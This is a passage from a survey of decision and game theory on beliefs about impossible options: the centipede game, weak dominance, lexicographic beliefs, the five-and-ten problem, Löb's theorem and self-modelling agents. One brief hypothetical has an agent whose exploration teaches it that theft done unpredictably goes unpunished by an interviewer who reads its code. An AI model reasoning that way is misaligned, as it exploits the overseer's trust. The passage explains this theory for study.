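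In the three-move game, strong belief therefore gives B the same plan as backward induction, though he explains the pass differently. In other games the plans can differ. Battigalli and De Vito (2021), in *Beliefs, Plans, and Perceived Intentions in Dynamic Games*, discuss a four-move example, adapted from Reny, in which Ann and Bob each have two turns. By backward induction, Bob would stop at his first turn if Ann passed. Under strong belief, he would explain her pass by supposing that she naively expects him to pass every time, which makes it rational for her to pass again. He would therefore pass at his first turn and stop at his second. Ann stops at once under both approaches, so the play of the game would not show which plan Bob had.

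### A plan as a belief about one's own behaviour

Most formal models of games assume that players do whatever they plan to do, so they cannot describe a case where A planned to stop but passed. Battigalli and De Vito distinguish a player's plan, which consists of her beliefs about what she will do at each point of the game, from her behaviour, which is what she would in fact do there. A player is rational if her plan is the best one given her beliefs about the others and her behaviour matches that plan.

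If A plans to stop, she therefore gives zero credence to passing at turn 1. Levi held that deliberating agents have no credences in their own options, but here the credence results from A's deliberation, and she does not use it to decide. She also has beliefs about what B would do if she passed. The framework requires these to be independent of her behaviour, so finding that she had passed would not change them. She can therefore work out that passing would bring her 0, even though she is certain that she will not pass. A similar requirement would have helped the agent in the cosmic-ray example, but it is an extra assumption that the ratio formula does not supply.

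Battigalli and De Vito derive backward induction from two assumptions about how players think. Each player plans optimally and, whatever has happened so far, believes that the others will carry out their plans from then on. At every point in the game, each player must also be certain that the others think this way, certain that the others are certain of it, and so on. No move can refute these beliefs, because they concern how players think, not what they do. When B sees A pass, he concludes that she planned to stop but didn't, and that she will stop at turn 3 as planned. So he stops, and he avoids the contradiction Bicchieri found because he gives up only the belief that A always does what she plans.

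B has to treat every departure from the plan as an isolated mistake, however many he sees. Binmore named the centipede game after a version with a hundred turns. At turn 98 of that game, B would have to regard A's 49 passes as 49 separate mistakes and still be certain that she would stop at turn 99. A single pass might well be a slip, but after 49 it is much more reasonable to think that A is following a different plan.

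### When one person moves twice

Asheim and Brunnschweiler argue that the paradox depends on one player moving more than once. In a three-move game with the same cut-offs of 1/3, they split A into two people with identical payoffs, one moving at turn 1 and the other at turn 3. If the first passes, B learns nothing about the second, so he has no reason to expect another pass.

They express this with a procedure that eliminates plans in rounds. In the split game, it works as follows:

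1. The player at turn 3 never gains by passing and would lose if the turn came, so the procedure removes that plan.
2. B must now be certain that the player at turn 3 will stop. His beliefs about the two players have to be independent, so he remains certain even after the first player passes. The procedure removes his plan to pass.
3. The first player must be certain that B will stop, so the procedure removes her plan to pass.

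In the original game, the procedure removes A's plan to pass twice in the first round and then ends. B gives that plan zero credence at the start but does not regard it as impossible. Because A moves at both turns 1 and 3, A's first pass can be evidence about the second, and after seeing it B may give a second pass a credence above 1/3. The procedure therefore allows B to stop or pass, and A to do either at turn 1.

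Asheim and Brunnschweiler's model of players' reasoning produces backward induction whenever each player moves once, but not always when someone moves twice. They know of no earlier model that does this. Their result also explains how Selten's separate agents change the problem. If a different agent moves at each turn, B cannot learn anything about A's later choice from her earlier one, so he loses the inference that would have led him to pass. When one person makes both of A's choices, anyone who thinks B should ignore her first pass needs a further reason to treat the two choices as unrelated.

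### What people do in laboratories

*An Experimental Study of the Centipede Game* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 1992) reported the first centipede experiment. Two players took turns deciding whether to end the game by taking the larger share of a growing pile of money. In theory, the first player should take it at once. According to EconPort, a Georgia State University website, this happened in only 7% of four-move games, 1% of six-move games and 15% of games with high payoffs. Other researchers have found the same departure from the theory with different payoffs, lengths of game, groups of subjects and numbers of players. A 2015 replication, *On Replication and Perturbation of the McKelvey and Palfrey Centipede Game Experiment*, also found that play moved towards immediate stopping somewhat faster than in the original.

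The second player got to move in at least 85% of McKelvey and Palfrey's games, so someone who knew these figures should have given that possibility high credence and formed expectations about later moves from experience. The experiment therefore helps show how to play against real people, and it may well be rational to pass against opponents who often pass. It does not test what B should plan if he is certain that A will stop.

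Researchers disagree about why people pass. *Evolution favours positively biased reasoning in sequential interactions with high future gains* (2025) notes that most explanations appeal either to limited ability to reason backwards or to concern for others. It suggests instead that evolution may have favoured an optimistic bias. In *An experimental study of constant-sum centipede games*, Fey, McKelvey and Palfrey tested a version in which the players' total payoff stays the same, so passing cannot make both better off. They report that subjects still often failed to choose the equilibrium, so a wish to increase the total cannot be the whole explanation.

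We cannot tell from choices alone whether people who pass are reasoning badly or reasoning well from unusual beliefs. Wang (2015), in *Belief and Higher-Order Belief in the Centipede Games*, asked subjects what they believed. Of the 120 students in the experiment, half played a three-move game in which the total payoff grew, and half played a version in which it stayed constant. Each student played 15 rounds in the same role, with changing partners. To justify passing, player A needed a credence above 1/3 that player B would pass, and B needed a credence above 2/3 that A would pass again.

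Each player first chose a plan for the whole game. A then forecast whether B had chosen to stop or pass, and B assigned percentages to the possible combinations of A's plan and forecast. If A had passed, B learned this and assigned the percentages again. The second set of percentages directly measures what B believes after a move that backward induction rules out.

Wang counted subjects as rational if their plans were the best response to their stated beliefs. The share of rational subjects was below 100% but not significantly below 80%, and it was higher in the constant-total game. B players often weren't fully convinced at the start that A was rational, although this belief became more common over the rounds in the constant-total game. Under strong belief, B would explain A's pass by concluding that she was rational and had expected B to pass. Few B players were certain of this after A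 passed, and even fewer were in the constant-total game, where the prospect of a larger total could not explain her move.

These measurements have limits. B counted as believing in A's rationality only if he was completely certain of it, so 95% confidence was not enough. A reported only which move she thought B was more likely to make. If she thought he was 40% likely to pass, she would forecast that he would stop, yet passing would be her best response because 40% is above her cut-off. Wang would then have classified a rational choice as irrational. B also chose his move before learning that A had passed, so the belief he reported afterwards could not have guided that choice.

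Aumann's theorem is compatible with all of this because it applies only if the players have common knowledge of rationality, and these players lacked even common initial belief in it. Two other research teams tested professional chess players on the assumption that they have this common knowledge, but Wang objects that nobody can verify that. The results count against strong belief as a description of ordinary people, but they do not show that B players who gave up their belief in A's rationality were right to do so.

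Asking people for plans can also change how they play. In *Strategy Method Effects in Centipede Games*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2025) had the same subjects play six centipede games move by move, by choosing from a full list of plans, and by choosing from a shorter list that merges plans with the same outcome. In the three-move game, A has four full plans, but the two that begin by stopping differ only in what she would do at turn 3, so the shorter list has three. Standard game theory predicts no difference between the methods, but subjects stopped later when they chose from the shorter list. Play from the full list did not differ significantly from move-by-move play in five of the six games.

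Hu and colleagues explain this with a model in which players expect others to be less sophisticated than themselves. The least sophisticated players choose at random. In the three-move game, such a player stops at turn 1 half the time if she chooses move by move or from four plans, two of which begin by stopping. If she chooses from the shorter list, she stops at turn 1 a third of the time. If B thinks he is facing such a player, he gives a second pass a probability of 1/2, which is above his cut-off of 1/3, so he passes. In this model, B has a positive credence in reaching turn 2, so he never needs a belief for a turn he thinks impossible.

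The full list comes closest to requiring the kind of plan the paradox concerns, because a player who stops at turn 1 must also state what she would do at turn 3. But her first choice ensures that turn 3 never comes, so her answer cannot affect her payment in that game. B has a better reason to answer carefully when he chooses a plan for turn 2, but only if he thinks A might pass.

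## Dominated strategies, ruled out by supposing them possible

In the centipede game, B needs beliefs about a turn that he expects never to reach. A similar conflict arises when two players each choose once, at the same time, and neither observes anything. Row chooses Up or Down and Column chooses Left or Right. The payoffs, with Row's first, are as follows:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
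| Down | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

Row does equally well with Up or Down if Column plays Left, but better with Up if Column plays Right. One strategy weakly dominates another if it does at least as well against every strategy the other player might choose, and better against at least one. A strategy is admissible if no other strategy, or random mixture of strategies, weakly dominates it. Only Up and Left are admissible here.

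If r is Row's credence in Right, Up is worth 1 to her and Down is worth 1 − r, so she has a reason to prefer Up only if r is above zero. Similarly, Column needs some credence in Down to have a reason to avoid the dominated strategy. Caution here means giving some credence to every strategy the other player has, which is regularity applied to strategies.

But a cautious Column never plays Right. If Row is certain that he is cautious, r is zero, Up and Down are both worth 1, and she has no reason to avoid Down. By the same argument, Column has no reason to avoid Right. Each might then play either strategy, which gives both a reason to be cautious again.

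The players can choose Up and Left, and neither would gain by changing. But Column can be certain that Row will play Up only if she has a reason to, and his certainty is part of what removes that reason.

The same problem affects iterated admissibility, a standard method of solving games by deleting every weakly dominated strategy, then repeating this in the smaller game until none remains. Deleting Down and Right together leaves Up and Left. But if the theorist deletes Down first, Right is no longer weakly dominated and survives, and if Right goes first, Down survives. Row rejects Down only because Column might play Right, which Column rejects only because Row might play Down. Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*, finds it puzzling that players can eliminate a strategy because of an opponent's strategy that they later eliminate too.

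### When admissibility is common knowledge

In Samuelson's model, each player has a set of strategies they might choose, which must contain exactly those that are admissible given what the other might play. Suppose that the players in the game above also know each other's sets. They cannot both be restricted to the safe strategy, because Down is admissible against a Column who plays only Left. They also cannot both be free to play either strategy. The only solutions are that Row plays Up while Column may play either strategy, or that Column plays Left while Row may play either. Common knowledge that both players respect admissibility does not determine which solution holds.

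*Common reasoning in games* (Cubitt and Sugden 2014) illustrates the same payoffs with two drivers approaching each other on a road with a shared middle lane for overtaking. Each is indifferent between staying behind a slow vehicle and overtaking safely, but they crash if both pull out. Cubitt and Sugden assume that how a driver breaks ties is private, so each must give some credence to anything the other could rationally do. It follows that one driver sometimes pulls out and the other never does, although nothing in the game distinguishes them.

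Both players can be cautious in Samuelson's model if they do not know each other's sets. Suppose that Row plays only Up and Column plays only Left, but each thinks the other may be the one who is free to choose. Row then gives Right some credence and Column gives Down some credence, so both have a reason to play safe, though each would lose that reason on learning that the other is playing safe.

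In other games the conflict becomes an outright contradiction. These payoffs have the structure of one of Samuelson's examples:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Down | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |

1. If Column might play Right, Row plays only Up.
2. If Row plays only Up, Column plays only Left.
3. If Column plays only Left, Down costs Row nothing, so she might play it.
4. If Row might play either strategy, Right is admissible for Column, so he might play it.

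The first two steps show that if Right is possible, then it is impossible, and the last two show the converse, that if Right is impossible, then it is possible.

The contradiction depends on Samuelson's requirement that players exclude a strategy only because it is inadmissible. Without it, Row could rule out Down for some other reason, but Samuelson wants to know what follows from admissibility alone. He suspects that the assumption to give up is common knowledge rather than admissibility. In one approach he mentions, Eddie Dekel and Drew Fudenberg make the players slightly unsure of each other's payoffs. The players then delete weakly dominated strategies once, and after that delete only strategies that do worse than some alternative whatever the other player does.

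Cubitt and Sugden's version of caution is less demanding, because it requires credence only in strategies that are best for the other player given his actual beliefs. In the second game, Column can be 90% confident of Up, which makes Left his only best choice, while Row is certain of Left and might play either strategy. They report that their conditions are consistent in every two-player game, but the conditions can be inconsistent with three players. Suppose Tom, Dick and Harry can each eat in their hotel rooms or in the restaurant. Tom wants to avoid Dick, Dick wants to avoid Harry, and Harry wants to avoid Tom, but they are otherwise indifferent about where they eat. If Dick might go to the restaurant, Tom stays in his room. Harry might then go, so Dick stays in his room. If Dick will certainly stay in his room, Tom might go to the restaurant. Harry then stays in his room, so Dick might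 go after all.

*Rationally Justifiable Play and the Theory of Non-cooperative Games* (Cubitt and Sugden, 1994) shows the general result that no theory assuming expected utility maximization, common knowledge and caution can classify every strategy in every game as justifiable or not. Their 2014 proposal no longer requires every strategy to be classified. It models the players' steps of reasoning, which may show that a strategy is permissible, show that it is not, or do neither. Caution is then consistent with common knowledge, but the theory can leave open whether Tom may eat in the restaurant.

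### Ranked beliefs

The standard repair represents an agent's credences with a ranked list of probability measures instead of a single one. Lawrence Blume, Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel introduced these lists, called lexicographic probability systems, in 1991. The agent compares its options by their expected values under the first measure. If two options tie, it compares them under the second, and so on. The name comes from the way dictionaries order words, using the second letter only when the first letters are the same.

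In the first game, let Row's first measure give probability 1 to Left and her second give probability 1 to Right. Her options have these values:

Up: 1 under the first measure, 1 under the second

Down: 1 under the first measure, 0 under the second.

The first measure produces a tie and the second breaks it in favour of Up. If Column ranks Up above Down in the same way, he plays Left. Both players are cautious, each expects the other to be, and they can be treated alike. The contradiction in the second game also disappears. Row again prefers Up on the tie-break, and Column plays Left without needing a tie-break, because his first measure gives probability 1 to Up.

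Row can no longer be certain in the ordinary sense that Column is rational. Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, count a player as believing something only if every measure on her list gives it probability 1. Row's second measure gives probability 1 to Right, which a cautious and rational Column would not play. They therefore use a weaker attitude called assumption. A player assumes an event if she considers it infinitely more likely than its negation. When there are finitely many possibilities and the list covers all of them, this means every measure down to some point on the list gives the event probability 1, and every measure after that point gives it probability 0. In this sense, Row assumes that Column is rational without ruling out that he is not.

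### What the lists must contain

The order of the later measures can matter as much as the first measure. Brandenburger gives an example in which Ann and Bob have identical interests. Ann can stop the game with 2 for each player. If she passes, Bob can stop with 1 each. If he passes too, Ann can stop with 0 each or pass a second time for 3 each.

Suppose Ann expects Bob to stop, so she stops at once. Bob's first hypothesis is that she does this, his second is that she passes and then stops, and his third is that she passes twice. On the second hypothesis he does better by stopping, so he plans to stop. Bob also assumes that Ann is rational, because neither plan that begins with a pass is rational for her, given what she expects of him. He can rank those two plans in either order, and the order he picks keeps both players from getting 3.

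This changes if Bob also considers it possible that Ann expects him to pass. Passing twice is rational for her if she expects that, but passing and then stopping is not rational under either belief. To assume that Ann is rational, Bob now has to rank passing twice above passing and then stopping, so he plans to pass. Bob's inference from an unexpected move therefore depends on which beliefs he thinks Ann might have.

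Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler represent those beliefs by types. Each type has a ranked list covering the other player's strategies and types, so the list includes beliefs about beliefs. A type structure is a collection of types for each player. A player is rational if her strategy is best by her list and her list has full support, which means it rules out none of the other player's strategies or types. "Rationality and common assumption of rationality" means that both players are rational, each assumes that the other is rational, each assumes that the other is rational and makes this assumption, and so on without end.

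This condition can hold in any finite game with a suitable type structure, but in a small structure the players can be stuck with beliefs like Bob's. Brandenburger and colleagues therefore look at complete structures, which contain a type for every full-support list and at least one type whose list leaves something out. They include that last type because a player who considers everything possible should consider it possible that the other player rules something out. In a complete structure, the strategies that players can choose with m levels of assumption are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of deleting weakly dominated strategies. In Row and Column's game, this gives Up and Left at every finite level.

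### Why the assumptions cannot go on for ever

The impossibility theorem concerns all the levels together. Suppose that

- the type structure is complete;
- it is continuous, which roughly means that similar full-support lists belong to similar types;
- at least one player has two strategies that give that player different payoffs against some choice by the other.

Then rationality and common assumption of rationality cannot hold. The third condition excludes only games in which neither player's choice ever affects their own payoff. Row and Column's game satisfies it, because Up and Down give Row different payoffs against Right. Lexicographic beliefs therefore explain why the players choose Up and Left at any finite level of assumption, but in such a structure they do not explain it when the levels continue without end.

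The problem comes from the length of the lists. Row must treat an irrational Column as infinitely less likely than a rational one, then a rational Column who does not assume that she is rational as infinitely less likely than one who does, and so on. In a complete and continuous structure, each further requirement excludes more of Column's possible types and needs its own dividing line in Row's list. A list of n measures has only n − 1 such lines, so after finitely many steps she reaches her first measure, and nothing ranks above it. Brandenburger and colleagues suspect that longer lists would not help as long as there is a first hypothesis, but they leave the question open.

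They also left open whether a complete structure could avoid the result by not being continuous. Keisler and Lee prove in *Common Assumption of Rationality* (2011) that it can. Every finite two-player game has a complete but discontinuous structure in which rationality and common assumption of rationality hold in at least one case. Whenever both conditions hold in a complete structure, the strategies players can choose are exactly the iteratively admissible ones.

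Keisler and Lee also show that any complete structure can be made continuous by changing which sets of types count as separate possibilities, while leaving the types and their beliefs the same. A full-support list must give each of these sets positive probability under some measure, so fewer lists have full support when there are more sets. Assuming an event also becomes harder, because a player must give some probability to every part of it. Keisler and Lee conclude that common assumption fails in continuous structures because the players are too cautious about assuming things, not because they know too little about each other. Strict regularity raised a similar question about what counts as possible. Here, the answer determines whether the players' reasoning can be completed, even though their beliefs stay the same.

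One can also keep continuity and ask for less caution. Column's type doesn't affect Row's payoff once his strategy is fixed, so she could be cautious about his strategies without giving weight to every type he might have. *Cautious Belief and Iterated Admissibility* (Catonini and De Vito, 2023) defines caution this way. A player "cautiously believes" an event if she considers both the event and each strategy compatible with it infinitely more likely than the event's negation. With these definitions, players can be cautious and rational, and have common cautious belief that they are, even in a complete and continuous structure. In the standard structure that contains every coherent hierarchy of lexicographic beliefs, the strategies they can choose are again exactly the iteratively admissible ones. Catonini and Yang had earlier obtained a similar possibility result by weakening the notion of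 assumption so that it concerns only the payoff-relevant parts of an event.

Other approaches do not use complete structures. *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2009) gives conditions for iterated admissibility that can always hold in a structure with finitely many states. According to *A Conceptually Well-Founded Characterization of Iterated Admissibility* (2019), Perea's version of common assumption can also hold in finite structures.

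Catonini and De Vito's second result, the one most relevant to Row and Column, is that iterated admissibility still follows if it is common certainty that everyone is cautious. Their predecessors' approaches could not allow this common certainty in some games. Under their result, Row can be certain that Column is cautious and still have a reason to avoid Down. Her list must include Right somewhere, and a cautious Column would never do best by playing Right, so her lower-ranked hypothesis must be that he chooses badly, which means she is not certain that he is rational.

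### Whether "infinitely less likely" means zero

By the traditional betting test, Row's credence in Right is zero. She would rather have a ticket that pays one cent if Column plays Left than one that pays a million dollars if he plays Right, because the one-cent ticket has a higher expected payoff under the first measure. Catonini and De Vito define "infinitely more likely" by a preference of this kind, which must hold whatever the sizes of the prizes. But Row would still prefer the million-dollar ticket to no ticket, whereas someone who had excluded Right completely would be indifferent.

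Her caution therefore affects her choice only when her options tie under her first measure. Suppose Down now gives Row a payoff of 1.01 if Column plays Left and minus a million if he plays Right, while her beliefs stay the same. Down is now better under her first measure, so she plays it and never consults the second. If she instead had an ordinary credence of one in a million in Right, Down would be worth about 0.01 and she would play Up. A lower-ranked hypothesis can never outweigh even a small gain under the first measure, as a tremble of fixed size can.

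There are two ways to interpret the list. Keisler and Lee describe the second measure as what the player believes on the supposition that the first hypothesis is false. On this interpretation, Row gives Right zero credence but still has a definite view about what would happen if Column played it. Values at zero credence are therefore neither undefined nor arbitrary. Conditional probability systems give a similar result, but here Row uses the supposition to break a tie without observing anything unexpected. On the other interpretation, Row gives Right an infinitesimal credence, greater than zero but smaller than any ordinary positive number. Row is then not certain that Column won't play Right, so the claim of certainty is rejected instead. Brandenburger and colleagues are content to describe such strategies as both included and excluded. Row's choice is the same either way, since Up beats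 Down on both interpretations.

On both interpretations, the repair gives up part of the original conflict. Row was supposed to be so sure of Column's caution and rationality that she ignored Right, but now she keeps it as a possibility to consider when breaking ties. That seems reasonable for a belief about another person, which could always be wrong. But Samuelson's players have knowledge, which he describes as stronger than even belief with probability 1. If Row knows in this sense that Column will play Left, her second measure gives probability to a move that her knowledge rules out, and lexicographic beliefs do not explain why she should let that measure break the tie.

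## The five-and-ten problem and programs that can prove what they will do

Row can keep Column playing Right as a lower-ranked hypothesis because Column might not be as she expects. A program that has proved what it will do can't keep a similar hypothesis about doing something else, since any other output would contradict arithmetic.

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, use the five-and-ten problem to show what can go wrong. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it cares only about money. The agent is a program with access to its own source code. Its surroundings are a second program, which pays $5 if the agent outputs 5 and $10 if it outputs 10. The agent works as follows:

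1. It searches for a long time for proofs of statements of the form "if I output 5, I get $x, and if I output 10, I get $y", where x and y can each be 0, 5 or 10.
2. If it finds such a proof with x greater than y, it outputs 5.
3. Otherwise, it outputs 10.

If the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5, although one would expect it to find no such proof and take the $10.

### How a correct proof leads to the wrong choice

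In the agent's logic, "if A, then B" is true whenever A is false. So if the agent outputs 5, both "if I output 10, I get nothing" and "if I output 10, I get $10" are true.

Let S be the statement "if I output 5, I get $5, and if I output 10, I get nothing". Suppose that S has a proof. Then:

1. The agent finds the proof.
2. Since $5 is more than nothing, it outputs 5.
3. It gets $5, so the first half of S is true.
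4. It does not output 10, so the second half is true as well, because its "if" clause is false.

So if S has a proof, S is true. This does not yet show that S has a proof, and without one the agent would take the $10. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, applies to formal systems such as Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true", it can also prove S. The system can prove that conditional by carrying out the four steps above, since they only trace what the agent's code does. It therefore proves S, and the agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

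The theorem is surprising because it seems we should accept "if S has a proof, then S is true" for any S. Its proof uses a self-referential sentence L, defined as "if L has a proof, then S is true".

1. Suppose L has a proof. The system can check that proof, so it can also prove that L has one. Combining this with L gives a proof of S.
2. We are assuming that the system can prove "if S has a proof, then S is true". So if L has a proof, S is true.
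3. That is exactly what L states, so the system has proved L.
4. The system can check this proof too, so it proves that L has a proof. By L, it follows that S is true.

The forum post *5 dollars is better than 10 dollars* gives a simpler example. An agent harms itself if it can prove that it will, and otherwise drinks coffee. Because such a proof would make the agent harm itself, Löb's theorem implies that the proof exists, and the agent harms itself. Its mistake is to treat a proof that it will do something as a reason to do it.

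Demski and Garrabrant call the agent's proof of S a spurious proof. The proof contains no error, so the agent cannot correct it by thinking for longer. People also make odd predictions about options they reject. Someone sure to take the $10 might think she would have to be blind to take the $5, but this does no harm because she still takes the $10. The program's odd prediction is harmful because it is about the better option and keeps the program from taking that option.

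### Changing the search or adding uncertainty

The agent's code may seem rigged, since the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof and the $10 if it doesn't. Suppose the agent instead looks for short proofs first and acts on the first one it finds about what both options pay. It then takes the $10, because the code of its surroundings makes it easy to prove that each bill pays its face value. But a spurious proof only has to show that the agent will not take the $10, without deriving what the surroundings would do if it did. Demski and Garrabrant argue that if the surroundings run on more complicated code that gives the same results, the shortest proof will be spurious.

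Limited computing power does not necessarily help. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb’s Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, proves a version of Löb's theorem for systems with limited resources. (The effect can also be useful. Critch applies it to programs that write proofs about one another and can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma as a result.)

A little uncertainty doesn't solve the problem either. An agent that is 95% confident it faces the five-and-ten problem can still find a spurious proof about that case. With a small chance of hardware failure, taking the $10 would have a positive probability, but the agent might then associate taking the $10 with being broken, as in the cosmic-ray example.

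### Doing the opposite of what it proves

One repair adds a rule to the start of the program: if the agent proves that it will take one bill, it takes the other. A comment in *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem* calls this the chicken rule. It blocks the spurious proof as follows:

1. From the code of the surroundings, arithmetic proves "if I output 10, I get $10".
2. A spurious proof would add "if I output 10, I get nothing".
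3. The agent cannot get both, so together these prove that it does not output 10.
4. The agent would find this proof and output 10. Arithmetic could prove that too, by tracing the code, and would contradict itself.

So if arithmetic is consistent and the agent searches thoroughly enough, the spurious proof does not exist and the agent takes the $10. The agent never has to do the opposite of what it has proved, because the rule, like Alice's plan to retaliate, prevents the situation it applies to.

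Soares and Fallenstein describe a version of UDT that gets the same protection without an added rule. It goes through the possible outcomes from best to worst and adopts the first plan it can prove leads to the outcome under consideration. If arithmetic proved that the algorithm would reject a certain plan, it would also prove that adopting the plan leads to the best outcome, because anything follows from a statement that has been proved false. The algorithm would then adopt the plan, contradicting the first proof. So if arithmetic is consistent, it contains no proof that the algorithm will reject any particular plan.

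The algorithm loses this protection when it evaluates another program. Suppose the other program always outputs "Low", and the payoffs for High, Medium and Low are 3, 2 and 1. Arithmetic proves that the program never outputs "Medium", and therefore also proves that if the program outputs "Medium", the program gets 3. The algorithm may then name Medium as the best option. Soares and Fallenstein ask whether it makes sense to talk about what such a program would get if it chose High, and whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent.

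Their algorithm is also an idealization, because it must determine whether a proof exists anywhere in arithmetic. It also handles only outcomes it can prove. If outcomes were uncertain, it would have to calculate a plan's expected value conditional on adopting that plan, and adopting it could have probability zero.

Doing the opposite can also make the agent misjudge what an option is worth. Suppose its search has no limit, and it takes the bill with the highest payoff it can prove. The $10 bill is worthless if there is a proof in arithmetic that the agent will not take it, and good otherwise. The rule ensures that no such proof exists, so the bill is good. But to prove this, the agent would have to prove "if there is a proof that I will not take the $10, then I will not take it". By Löb's theorem, it would then be provable in arithmetic that the agent will not take the $10, which the rule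 excludes. So the agent cannot prove that the $10 bill is good. It can prove that the $5 bill is worth $5, so it takes that bill. The example is contrived, but a predictor who worked by proving theorems about the agent's code could set such a payoff.

### Trying the other option at random

The agent could also learn what the $10 pays through epsilon-exploration, in which it takes each option with at least some small probability. If it plays similar games often enough, it will see that taking the $10 brings $10. This differs from waiting for a cosmic ray because the agent is working normally when it explores.

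The agent must not be able to predict when it will explore. If it could, it might treat the $10 it got while exploring as irrelevant to its ordinary choices. Demski and Garrabrant suggest having the agent take a different action whenever it is too sure what it will do, which is a probabilistic version of doing the opposite of what it proves it will do.

By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it takes an action unpredictably, which may differ from what happens when it takes that action routinely. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an agent applies for a job as a security guard, and the interviewer can read its source code. A theft committed only as a random experiment may go unpunished, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may excuse it as a one-off. The agent could conclude that stealing is worthwhile. But if it stole routinely, the interviewer would see this in its code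 and not hire it.

Exploration also requires that choices repeat and that mistakes be tolerable. An agent that explores would sometimes have to choose a year of torture over a donut.

### Forgetting one's own decision rule

Chris_Leong traces the trouble to the agent's knowledge that it maximizes its payoff, since this tells it what it will do. Suppose it forgets this and knows only that it takes the $5 with some probability p and the $10 otherwise. A strategy is then worth

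5p + 10(1 − p) = 10 − 5p,

which is highest when p is zero. The agent takes the $10 without having explored. Chris_Leong regards doing the opposite of what one proves as a trick that lets an agent act as if it had forgotten.

This is how the problem looks to an outside observer, who can put different agents in the same situation and see which does best. Demski and Garrabrant object that such an observer has already solved most of the problem by separating the agent from the rest of the world. An agent inside the world has to find that separation itself. This is easy in the five-and-ten problem, because the surroundings use the agent's output only once. If the world also contains copies of the agent and predictors who have studied it, the agent has to decide which of them would change with its output.

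### Agents that model themselves, in 2025 and 2026

Demski and Garrabrant used the five-and-ten problem to show how little we understand about evaluating actions, even when the agent knows everything else about its situation. They were not worried that future machines would fail to take the larger bill. Recent work on self-modelling agents mostly replaces proofs with probabilities, but a similar difficulty reappears.

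*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. These agents choose by a form of EDT, so they need a prediction for every action they might take. The paper therefore assumes a "grain of uncertainty", meaning that the agent gives every possible history nonzero probability. This is easy to arrange at the start, for example by including the hypothesis that everything happens at random. But in the long run, an agent that always acts the same way in the same situation can become certain of its own behaviour and give its other actions probability zero.

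Meulemans and colleagues fill in the missing predictions with a "conditional completion", which uses a series of models that give every action some probability and come ever closer to the agent's actual beliefs. In their example, two copies of an agent play a prisoner's dilemma, and each is certain that both will cooperate. If the models give probability 1 − ε to both cooperating and ε to both betraying, then given that one betrays, the other does too, so cooperating is better. If the models instead give the ε to one agent betraying while the other cooperates, betraying is better, although the agent's beliefs about what will actually happen are the same in the limit. For one of their equilibrium concepts, they settle such questions with a distribution that someone outside the agent supplies.

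They also prove that if an agent's initial hypotheses include the truth about the world and itself, its predictions of what will actually happen become accurate. This guarantee does not cover predictions about actions it never takes. When agents are also unsure about their rewards, any deterministic behaviour can be optimal given suitable beliefs, and nothing that happens will contradict those beliefs. An agent could take the $5 forever because it is convinced that taking the $10 would be a disaster. Unlike the spurious proof, this conviction does not follow from the agent's code, but in both cases the agent never takes the $10 and so never learns what would happen if it did. Meulemans and colleagues conclude that such agents need to explore, and leave adapting the known methods to future work. They set FDT aside as hard to formalize in their framework.

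Giving every possibility a positive probability also does not ensure good predictions. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) examine a variant of AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable environment. The variant predicts its own actions and observations as one sequence, and it never gives a finite sequence probability zero. Yet for some sequences of actions chosen by an adversary, it fails to learn that its environment repeats each action back to it. Wyeth and Hutter do not know whether the agent's own choices would produce such a sequence. They prefer a version that can consult a "reflective oracle", which answers questions about programs that can also consult the oracle. That version avoids the learning problem but still assumes unlimited computation.

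A related problem arises for AI systems that only answer questions, because people may act on a forecast and so change whether it comes true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) suggests asking such a system what would happen if its answer had no influence, for instance because someone deleted it immediately. It warns that if this supposition contradicts what the system has learned, the conditional probability is undefined and any answer could appear valid. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects that a person who reads the answer knows the supposition is false, so the answer may describe the wrong world. It asks instead for a forecast that will be correct once someone has read it. Usually several forecasts meet this condition. If a bank will fail when the published probability of failure is above 50% and survive otherwise, forecasts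 of 0% and 100% would each be correct if published. Similarly, a suitably designed agent in the five-and-ten problem could make either "I will take the $5" or "I will take the $10" a true prediction.

### Supposing a false statement of mathematics

FDT avoids the search for proofs. An FDT agent starts with a diagram that shows what depends on the output of its decision procedure. It sets the output to 10, recomputes whatever depends on it, and finds that it would get $10. But the theory does not explain where the diagram comes from. Yudkowsky and Soares first write FDT using an operation that revises the agent's credences as if a given logical statement were true. They don't know how to define this operation, so they require the diagram as an input. They describe working out the diagram from observation as perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

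They consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians comfortably reason about unproved conjectures even though either the conjecture or its negation is probably a contradiction. This comparison suits an agent that has not yet worked out its own output. It is less helpful for an agent that has proved what its output will be, since mathematicians do not normally ask what else would be different if a theorem were false.

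When mathematicians suppose something they know to be impossible, they usually do so to refute it. To prove that there is no largest prime number, a mathematician supposes that there is one and derives a contradiction. Schwarz observes that in such arguments mathematicians accept "if A were true, B would be true" whenever B follows from A, however absurd B is. If FDT's suppositions work this way, he writes, the theory is doomed. Suppose FDT in fact recommends one-boxing. Then supposing that it recommends two-boxing leads to a contradiction, from which anything follows, including that the closed box would have been empty and that it would have contained a million dollars.

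Schwarz's second worry is that the agent's credences would be incoherent. While the agent supposes the false output, it presumably remains certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that its procedure does not give that output. It would then be certain of the axioms and also of something they rule out, but probability theory requires anything that follows from a certainty to be certain too. Yudkowsky and Soares say that FDT can borrow a theorem of Joyce's that derives the maximization of expected value from conditions on preference and belief. Schwarz doubts this, because the theorem assumes that credences stay coherent under supposition.

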